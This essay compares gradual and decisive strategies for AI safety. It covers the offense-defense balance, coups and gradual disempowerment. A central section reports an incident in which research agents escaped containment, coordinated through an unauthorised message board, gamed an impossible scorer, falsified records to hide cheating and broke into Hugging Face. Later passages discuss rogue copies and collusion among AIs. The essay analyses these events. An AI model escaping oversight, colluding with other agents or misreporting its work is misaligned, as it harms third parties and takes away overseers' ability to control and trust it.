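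Christiano expects AI progress to be gradual but still fast. He thinks the world will go from heavily affected by AI to unrecognisable within years, not decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, and that a takeover could be abrupt even after a gradual build-up. He can therefore disagree with Yudkowsky about how smooth progress will be and still agree with much of what he says about urgency. A government that takes five years to pass and apply a law would be too late on either view.

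Thresholds are meant to give institutions an early signal, but when progress is gradual, a company can cross one without anybody being sure. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of its report on Anthropic, thought the company had since crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as well. If a threshold is unclear and a company's own staff decide whether it has been crossed, the signal may come months late.

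### The attack on Hugging Face

The hope that warnings will come first had its clearest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and was relying on isolation to contain them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of events that began two months earlier.

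| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
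| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its own agents to it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log.

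The agents do not seem to have been seeking money or power. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the required answers. But according to their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject it if they had cheated. No such check existed, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions.

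The agents also stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because the information would be useful to the group and because they generally tended to help other agents. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help others. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, which agents had produced while testing ways to hide cheating from the scorer.

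In many respects this is the kind of early failure that gradualists expected. AI systems escaped their containment, cooperated without permission and tampered with records, all skills a hostile AI would need, and nobody died. The behaviour escalated over about nine weeks, from one failed attempt to reach the internet to an attack by hundreds of agents. It grew out of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, a problem researchers had studied for a decade. As Christiano predicted, the agents revealed what they could do instead of waiting for a better opportunity. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards, and OpenAI and other companies changed their security as a result of the incident.

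But the warnings did not prevent the attack. OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents in May, late June and early July. It fixed particular weaknesses but did not grasp that agents were organising through a message board. OpenAI accepts in its report, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The discovery on 20 July came 73 days after the first attempt on 8 May. At the current rate, task horizons would have grown by about 60 percent in that time. The evidence was available, but people had to recognise it among a huge number of odd but harmless events while running evaluations that they wanted to finish.

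A sceptic could also point out that the group was more capable than its members. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A developer could measure each agent accurately and still fail to foresee what a thousand of them would do once they could communicate. This is a plausible source of sudden change even without a sudden improvement in the underlying model.

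The investigators also do not know how the behaviour began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wanted a full inquiry to answer, including whether the misbehaviour had emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs had reinforced it. The six-day investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The best evidence on whether this failure grew gradually may therefore exist only inside OpenAI.

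The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more alarming possibility. In a passage quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, he wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue copies inside OpenAI after 12 July. He did not claim that this had happened, which would take stronger evidence. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and later stopped all training and use of the research model. But the outside investigators could not rule out such copies, because their remit ended at 13 July and agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

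Cotra, who took part in the investigation, called the incident far more severe than any earlier one on the public record, and was not sure that people would get another warning as clear before it was too late. Her doubt is reasonable. This attack was easy to recognise because the agents wrote out their plans in words, targeted a company that could detect them, and caused an outage. Future agents might do none of these things, especially if training removes the habits that got these agents caught but not the tendency to cheat. A gradualist can answer that developers now know what to look for and have less excuse for missing the next case, although OpenAI had not learned enough to stop another of its models from reaching the internet in September.

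## Whether a world with many AI developers can be defended

The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and the company told the public about it within days. If defenders can usually contain a dangerous AI this well, nobody has to stop every careless developer, and Yudkowsky's argument for a decisive act loses one of its premises. But if one escaped system can kill everybody, good laws and mostly careful companies will only delay the disaster. So the number of AI developers the world can survive depends on the balance of attack and defence, meaning the resources needed to do enormous damage compared with those needed to prevent it.

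### What a nine-to-one advantage is worth

In an online discussion, one participant imagined that well-intentioned, well-coordinated groups controlled 90 percent of the compute that matters for AI, while misaligned AI and other bad actors controlled the other 10 percent. The participant thought the well-intentioned groups could plausibly defend themselves by denying their opponents resources, strengthening vital infrastructure and threatening retaliation.

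Suppose that stopping an attack takes *r* times as much compute as launching it. Defenders with 90 percent of the compute can stop attackers with 10 percent if *r* is at most 9, but they lose if it is higher. With 99 percent of the compute, they can stop the attackers if *r* is at most 99.

But the defending companies use most of their compute to serve customers and develop new models, whereas a hostile AI can use all of its compute to attack. If defenders have 90 percent of all compute and use a tenth of it for defence, that gives them 9 percent to defend with, against the attackers' 10, so defence works only if it takes less compute than attack.

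It also matters whether one defence can protect many targets, as a software fix protects every computer that installs it, or whether each target needs its own, as a building needs its own guard. If a hundred sites each needed separate protection against a full-strength attack, defenders who used all their compute would have 0.9 percent of the world's total for each site. Each unit of compute used for defence would then have to counter about eleven units used for attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it is why attackers have often had the advantage in history.

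These calculations assume that the outcome of an attack depends on how much compute each side has, which isn't true of every attack. If one modest computer could design a plague that killed everyone, attackers with 0.1 percent of the world's compute would be as dangerous as attackers with 10 percent. As training costs fall, attackers will also need a smaller share of the world's compute to build a dangerous system.

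A commenter on Critch's first essay thought people were too quick to assume that defence would fail. They suggested that the first project to build a safe AGI might protect people by making them more resilient, even if other projects continued. They also asked why deterrence and coordination wouldn't keep the peace between several sides that could all do great damage. A misaligned AI might extort people with threats that an aligned one would refuse to make, but the commenter doubted that this would be a large advantage. They granted that extortion works better when many people can each hand over control separately, and that attackers often have the advantage by default. They mainly disputed that extinction was very likely.

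Deterrence probably works better between states, which might threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, than against a rogue AI. A state has cities and leaders to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have nothing to lose, so it might attack even with poor odds. Resilience doesn't have this weakness, because a secure computer is just as hard to break into when the attacker has nothing to lose.

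### When only prevention works

Some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that no amount of resilience is enough. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

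Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have destroyed many cities.

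Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade, so the term includes events much less severe than existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

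AI could make the world vulnerable in two of the ways he describes. Cheap AI might let almost anyone cause mass destruction, as in the story about glass and batteries. Or a few powerful developers might have strong incentives to risk everyone's lives, as two nuclear powers would if each could expect to survive by striking first. Governments have a better chance of dealing with the second danger, because it involves few enough companies or states that they can negotiate.

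Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would not help much against the first danger. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the number required could fall anywhere within six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the supply of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of an order. This lowers the chance of devastation by about 5 percentage points, or 10 if the range is three orders.

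Deterrence can't stop people who don't mind dying either. Bostrom concludes that general protection against such technologies would require extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag" that everybody would wear around the neck. AI would monitor its cameras and microphones for suspicious activity. He concludes that dangers from states' own incentives would also require strong global governance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures because he thinks people already know them well.

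The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warned against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. His demand for data is fair, but a trend might not reveal a black ball in advance. No chart of bomb sizes made before 1945 would have predicted the Hiroshima bomb. Bostrom's argument shows that such technologies are possible, but not that AI is one of them.

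### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has the best-known programme for making prevention less necessary. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and "decentralized" means that the defences should not depend on a central authority being good or competent.

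He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months with little action from anyone else.

Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he doubts that this can solve the problem permanently. If destruction is still easier than protection once both technologies are mature, defenders will eventually lose the advantage of starting first. Buterin's programme therefore depends on the long-run balance between protection and destruction, as well as on which technologies are developed first.

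The objection Buterin found most compelling came from critics in the AI safety community, who said his programme would be fine with fifty years to go, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In reply, he proposed legal liability, mainly for users but perhaps also for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. For example, a hospital that might have to pay for an attack launched from its computers would have a strong reason to secure them.

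Although he is a leading advocate of defence, he would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if liability proved too weak. This might be done with industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would offset a 90 percent cut in about 15 months and a 99 percent cut in about 31. It would take longer if the shortage of compute slowed research.

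Buterin sums up his preference as giving the sheep better armour instead of hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo (2025), who led the *AI 2027* forecast, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that armour is preferable where it is available. But he argues that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, so the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy even if some weaker ones are not.

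### How far behind a defender can be

In one *AI 2027* scenario, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He also thinks that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

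Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would be too large during a fast takeoff. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI. He expects the extra work of alignment to set a careful company back by more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lead seems fine, since a takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years.

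They could both be right, but about different speeds of progress. If AI research proceeds ten times as fast as it used to, a six-month lag equals five years of progress at the old rate. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, it equals about eleven months. But building factories involves physical processes, such as cement setting, that take as long for a superintelligence as for anyone else, so a lead in research becomes a lead in factories only after a delay.

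Having many developers also helps less if their systems fail together. If five developers each have a 50 percent chance of aligning their AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent when their results are independent, but only 50 percent when they all succeed or fail together. Another participant in the discussion noted that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so their results will not be fully independent.

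The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that if all the powerful AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson answered that a single defector could expose the plot, and that people could offer it a reward for doing so. Courts and contracts might make that offer more believable than a promise from an AI that was betraying its owners. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which accusations were true once the AIs were much smarter than humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another even when it hurt their own scores, which supports his worry. But they all worked inside one company's evaluation, so their behavior is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

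Aligned AIs would have a further handicap, because their owners have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes defensive AIs that work as private guards, police, soldiers or secret agents. A private guard could protect its clients' computers but might have no right to enter anyone else's. An AI police force could usually act only after a crime and only in its own country, and an army that acted abroad could start a war. A hostile AI would ignore these limits. Defenders would have legal sources of money, public trust and help from the authorities, but these advantages may or may not make up for the handicap.

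In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expects good AGIs to fail in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them with enough power. The remaining options he considers are all extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or letting friendly AGIs act without accepting human correction. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that if nobody carries out a pivotal act, the number of AGIs able to improve themselves will probably keep growing, even if their owners can all control them, which would leave defenders facing more potential attackers every year.

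An attacker also needs to win in only one field. If a hostile AI can take over through biology alone, perfect computer security won't stop it. Suppose an attacker could take over by winning in any one of five fields, and defenders have a 99 percent chance of holding each field in any year. They then have a 95 percent chance of holding all five for one year, but only a 60 percent chance over ten years. It is important to examine each field separately because the weakest one matters most.

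### Computer systems

Attackers are quickly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from network-attack tests in April and May 2026. In its May analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the Institute found that progress was ahead of the earlier trend.

The institute also estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If a company restricts a dangerous new ability when it first appears, chosen defenders have roughly that long to use the model to find and fix flaws before anybody can download one that is equally good at exploiting them. OpenAI did this in September, when it limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

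A head start of a few months could be useful. If defenders fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41 percent would be left after four months and 21 percent after seven. But attackers may need only one flaw, and the next model will find flaws that this one missed. The head start also disappears if someone steals the restricted model, and it doesn't protect organisations that don't install the fixes.

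Buterin expects defenders to have a strong advantage in computer security in the long run. If everyone has excellent bug-finding AI, software developers can run it before they release their code, so attackers will have little left to find. He accepts that bugs will survive in software that isn't critical for security, and in software where the hard part is working out what people want it to do, but he thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. This view is optimistic, as he acknowledges, but fixes are easy to copy, which makes computer security one of the best fields for defenders.

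His argument requires the tools to spread, whereas OpenAI's restriction works by keeping them scarce. A sensible compromise would be to give a new ability first to the people who maintain important software, then widen access soon after. In the next few years, old and neglected systems will probably remain easy targets, while well-maintained ones could become much harder to attack.

### Disease

Biology looks considerably worse for defenders, because a pathogen copies itself while people have to manufacture and install every air filter. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as currently strongly favouring attackers, though it describes its ratings as speculative.

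The most direct evidence on whether AI helps people with the practical work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial of 153 novices found that AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help them with laboratory biology. This is mildly reassuring about those models and those users.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later systems. The best models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The trial was also fairly small for measuring rare successes. If 5 percent of unaided novices can complete a difficult procedure, about four people in a group of 76 will succeed. If AI doubles that rate, about eight will succeed in the other group, and a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. A study of novices also can't show how much AI would help a trained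 virologist, or what a misaligned AI could do with money and a laboratory.

Buterin still thinks people could make a biological attack much less reliable. He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would divide transmission by 18. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold reduction would lower that to about one or less. A tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading.

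An attacker could also design around these defences. One commenter suggested that an attacker could make a virus that common filters miss, or use other weapons against the few people who had prepared. Buterin admits that his measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and that a full biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. Clean air and early detection are still worth having because they would also help against ordinary epidemics and don't require advanced AI. But while most buildings lack them, preventing dangerous people and systems from making pathogens will matter more than defending against those pathogens.

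### Persuasion and force

Better locks and filters are useless if an AI persuades people not to install them. Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. He thinks protecting officials, politicians and key programmers may be enough in the short run. Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Kokotajlo objects that if nobody has solved alignment, the AI giving the warnings may be as untrustworthy as the one doing the manipulating.

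Yudkowsky's question is a good test, because the protective tool would be much simpler than a defence against superintelligence. But the tool's absence is better evidence of low effort than of difficulty, since people may have failed to build it only because nobody paid for it. There is too little evidence to say whether persuasion will favour attackers or defenders in the long run.

Defence against physical force depends most on how evenly power is spread. Kokotajlo points out that a country such as France could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to a huge robot army built by the American and Chinese economies. Finnveden suggests that a government could have different companies' AI run separate military units, so that no single system controlled them all, though he worries that the systems would collude. Countries have never been able to reliably block a nuclear attack, so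 they have relied on threats of retaliation and on limiting who has the bomb. Seven decades after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states. If AI makes weapons of that power much easier to build, staying safe in this way will depend on limiting who can build them.

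## Who would hold power under each strategy

Anyone who can stop the world from building dangerous AI can probably make it do other things too, so a decisive act that worked would usually leave somebody with great power over everyone else. Gradual steering keeps power spread among many companies and governments, but these institutions may need people less and less as AI takes over the work people do for them. People could then lose their influence without anyone intending to take it.

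### What else the power could do

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that an AI laboratory with enough force to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. The governments he expects to resist the laboratory would therefore have good reason to do so. He says anyone who prefers using such force to ordinary political influence must be extremely confident about how politics will go. He admits that winning such restrictions through politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival is.

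Yudkowsky expects the ability to destroy AI chips to carry over to other purposes, so supporters of the act probably could not build an AI that can do that and nothing else. An AI that can get past the defences around every country's data centres can probably also get past those around its parliament and army. The AI would be limited only by what it was willing to do, and whoever chose that limit might be able to change it.

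The objection is weaker for acts that don't rely on force. If many countries enhanced their citizens' intelligence, the enhanced people would have no common commander. The fifty copied researchers are a harder case because, although they would start without an army, a group that can do thousands of years of thinking in a few months could probably get one.

### Soares's plan for handing the power on

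Soares agrees that a small group should not decide how the future goes. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't see one, so he expects the job to fall to whoever is in a position to do it. He thinks that group should end the acute danger and then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral views to improve. He thinks that making present values permanent, usually called lock-in, would be as tragic as if the Romans had done it with theirs two thousand years ago, whether a company, a nation or all of present-day humanity did it. He rejects even a binding vote of all humanity that settled everything at once.

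He has several reasons to expect that the group would keep its promise. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity can take its time, and scientists have often solved problems that looked hard. A group that has solved alignment will have shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expects such a group to be willing to give up power. Most people would do badly by their own standards if they fixed their current morals forever, and he thinks sensible people can see this. Every serious alignment researcher he knows of is also trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future.

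These are mostly reasons to trust alignment researchers, who might not be the ones in charge. Researchers at a company work for its executives, and a government might take over the project. Whoever ends up commanding it will probably have wanted power more than most people do, or they wouldn't have risen so far. What they said earlier about sharing power is weak evidence of what they would do, because they didn't yet have it to give up.

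Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give a more specific reason for doubt in their work on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs help from many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI could do all of their work. The head of a company or state might replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Somebody might secretly train a loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

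A group preparing a decisive act would need sole access to such an AI and would need the AI to keep obeying the group when governments ordered a stop. Both make a coup easier. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several independent bodies. But an AI that refused every illegal use of force would also refuse to destroy other countries' computers. The developer would have to add an exception for the decisive act, which a would-be dictator could also use. One participant in a discussion of AI-enabled coups pointed out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it during the coup and can't easily have other people check it, so a misaligned system could easily take advantage of them.

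Soares wants humanity to avoid lasting decisions until it is ready, but somebody has to keep the world safe in the meantime. The longer these guardians are needed, the more likely it is that they or their successors will decide to keep their power. If the chance of that were 1 percent each year, it would happen within fifty years about 40 percent of the time. A shorter guardianship would reduce this risk but leave humanity less time to think.

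Soares replies that the moral danger is no reason to do nothing, because then everyone dies. The strength of this reply depends on how likely people are to die without a decisive act. Suppose the act would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent. If a permanent dictatorship also counts as a failure, the act is worthwhile only if the chance that the people who carry it out never give up power is below about 47 percent. If the chance of survival without the act is 2 percent, this threshold rises to about 98 percent. These figures assume that everyone who survives under gradual steering keeps their freedom, which may be too optimistic.

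### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit defends gradual steering against those who want a pivotal act, but in 2025 he and several colleagues also described how a gradual future could go badly wrong, through what they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. AI could remove this dependence even if its abilities never jumped suddenly and no system ever rebelled.

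The process could start at work. A company replaces some of its staff with cheaper AI, and its competitors must do the same or lose business. Later it replaces managers too, because waiting for a person to approve each decision slows the company down. People lose their wages and the ability to bargain by withholding their labour.

Governments have less reason to listen to citizens once AI does most of their work. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies doesn't depend on taxing wages, and one with AI officials and police doesn't have to worry that its staff will refuse orders. Politicians may still sign laws, but they rely on AI to draft, explain and apply them.

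Culture could change at the same time. In the past, beliefs that killed their followers or made them unproductive tended to die out. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, and increasingly produces content for other AI, harmful ideas can spread even when the people who believe them do badly.

Each of these changes would make the others worse. Wealthy AI companies could lobby for laws that speed up automation, and popular culture could persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. Every step might look reasonable, or at least unavoidable, to the people taking it. By the time they wanted to reverse course, they might have no useful labour to withhold and no office with real authority. In the worst case, the economy would use up the land and energy that people need to live. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks a future in which people survive with very little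 well-being, because AI has taken most of the resources, should also count as an existential threat.

Kulveit and his colleagues don't think it is enough to make each AI follow its designers' intentions. A company's AI could do exactly what the company wants while the company stops serving people. This is a serious problem for gradual steering, since many of its measures examine one model at a time. Such tests can show that a model won't attack anyone, but they can't show how voters will be affected when many harmless models have taken over the civil service.

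Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event will cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake content has ruined public debate. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

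Everybody would notice the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, whereas in Kulveit's scenario the economy might keep growing while people lost control of it. Kasirzadeh's scenario is easier to picture, but she doesn't fully show that the loss would be permanent, since earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and uses COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but societies also recovered from it.

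### Whether everyone would lose out

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of Kulveit's story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. Even if nobody earns a wage, some people will own land, companies and computers, and if AIs own nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AIs earn wages, companies can quickly make more of them, so competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

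Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so the state becomes much more important once people can't earn a living. Another defender of the argument said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

An invented example shows where Davidson and Kulveit differ. Suppose people control 99 percent of all capital, and the other 1 percent belongs to companies whose AI managers in practice answer to nobody. If people's capital grows by 20 percent a year, because they spend some of their income, and the companies' capital grows by 30 percent, the two shares will be equal after about 57 years. A one-third tax on the companies' gains would make the growth rates equal. This supports Davidson's view that the economic problem has simple solutions, but also Kulveit's view that everything would then depend on a government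 willing to use them.

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture as well, since they decide what to buy. He expects those who consume harmful material to do visibly badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He notes that anonymous social media accounts whose owners have very little money already influence the beliefs of some very rich people. One commenter suggested that AI could also help groups defending human interests, because good content may become so cheap that they could compete with 1 percent of the funding.

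Davidson's strongest point is about the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. He finds it hard to see how they could all lose power without misaligned AI. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them if they are about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it.

Kulveit questions how much power such people have, because the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. For example, the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends it. However, another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their powers quietly. People who wanted those powers fought for them, and in these struggles Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne.

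Another of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then giving AI full control of their domains. If enough leaders did so, the others would have to follow or fall behind. Leaders might also fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the benefits.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. To make the strongest case that it could happen, he imagined a world with about twenty frontier companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. People there prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, and those who object use AI less and lose ground. He found this case more convincing than he had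 expected.

The extreme concentration of power would matter most to people outside the elite, for whom it makes little practical difference whether a few hundred owners keep control or lose it too. Gradual steering doesn't prevent a sudden seizure of power either. A president could replace the army with obedient AI even if every developer complied with the safety laws. If only a few licensed companies were allowed to build the strongest systems, he would also have fewer people to control.

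Gradual change should at least give people time to respond. Davidson also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. If it made honest progress on alignment, millions of copies would soon correct the remaining misalignment, and if it sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But he admits that mild misalignment might persist, or that people might choose a more flattering AI even if they knew how to build a truthful one.

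### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. He borrows the image, from a history of warfare, of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. He also expects people to act on what they think AI will do, just as frightened customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. The expectation of superhuman AI alone could therefore cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a social singularity.

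This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens resisting surveillance. In her account, though, the government responds by watching them more closely. The events of 2026 support Jedlička to some extent, since worries about AI influenced American voters and over a thousand people signed a letter calling for slower progress. But resistance may not make people safer, because a frightened government might rely more on AI police or race harder against a country with less opposition.

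Resistance also has to come early, because a general strike is a serious threat when people do most of the work but not when they do 5 percent of it. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk with a financial crisis to explain why warning signs may come too late. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked healthy until reserves were so low that one shock could bring it down. After the crisis, central banks began to test how banks would cope with sudden losses. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable society is to AI, though researchers still have to develop them.

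She also shows how sensible officials could approve every step towards disaster. Under the precautionary principle, officials should reject a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm, but one more AI system adds very little risk. If each of a hundred systems added an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, an official who judged them one at a time might approve them all, even though together they would create a risk of almost 10 percent. Gradual steering therefore needs somebody to set a limit on the total risk.

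### What a decisive act would change

Vredenburgh argues that accumulative risk could remain even if AI stopped becoming more capable, because the risk comes from widespread use without suitable safeguards. A decisive act that blocked only stronger models would still let companies put existing ones into banks, ministries and power grids. It would probably limit gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of fragile world that Kasirzadeh describes.

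An act that destroyed nearly all AI hardware would stop both processes, but only while somebody enforced the restriction. Once people had learned to align AI and lifted it, companies and states would compete again, and well-behaved AI could still make human labour worthless. The act would therefore postpone the loss of influence. The delay could be useful if people spent it deciding who should own AI and how citizens could keep control of a state that no longer needed their work. Citizens would have more bargaining power while their labour still mattered.

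The pivotal act would also take influence from nearly everyone immediately. People outside the group that controlled the AI could not overrule it. Gradual disempowerment might leave them in much the same position after several decades, but Soares's guardians would intend to give the influence back.

Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control of advanced AI to guard against decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Separate protections seem right, but central control again raises the question of who would oversee those in control, even if they are a treaty organisation.

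### Why some risk may be worth keeping

One respondent to the EA Forum question that contrasted the two strategies suggests that complete security may be undesirable, because it would probably require people to solve politics to some extent and lock in today's values. Humanity might later conclude, after very careful thought, that those values were badly wrong. The respondent's deliberately extreme example is a conclusion that the world should be destroyed because preventing suffering matters most. The respondent doesn't expect this, but would accept some risk of accidental catastrophe to avoid making present values permanent.

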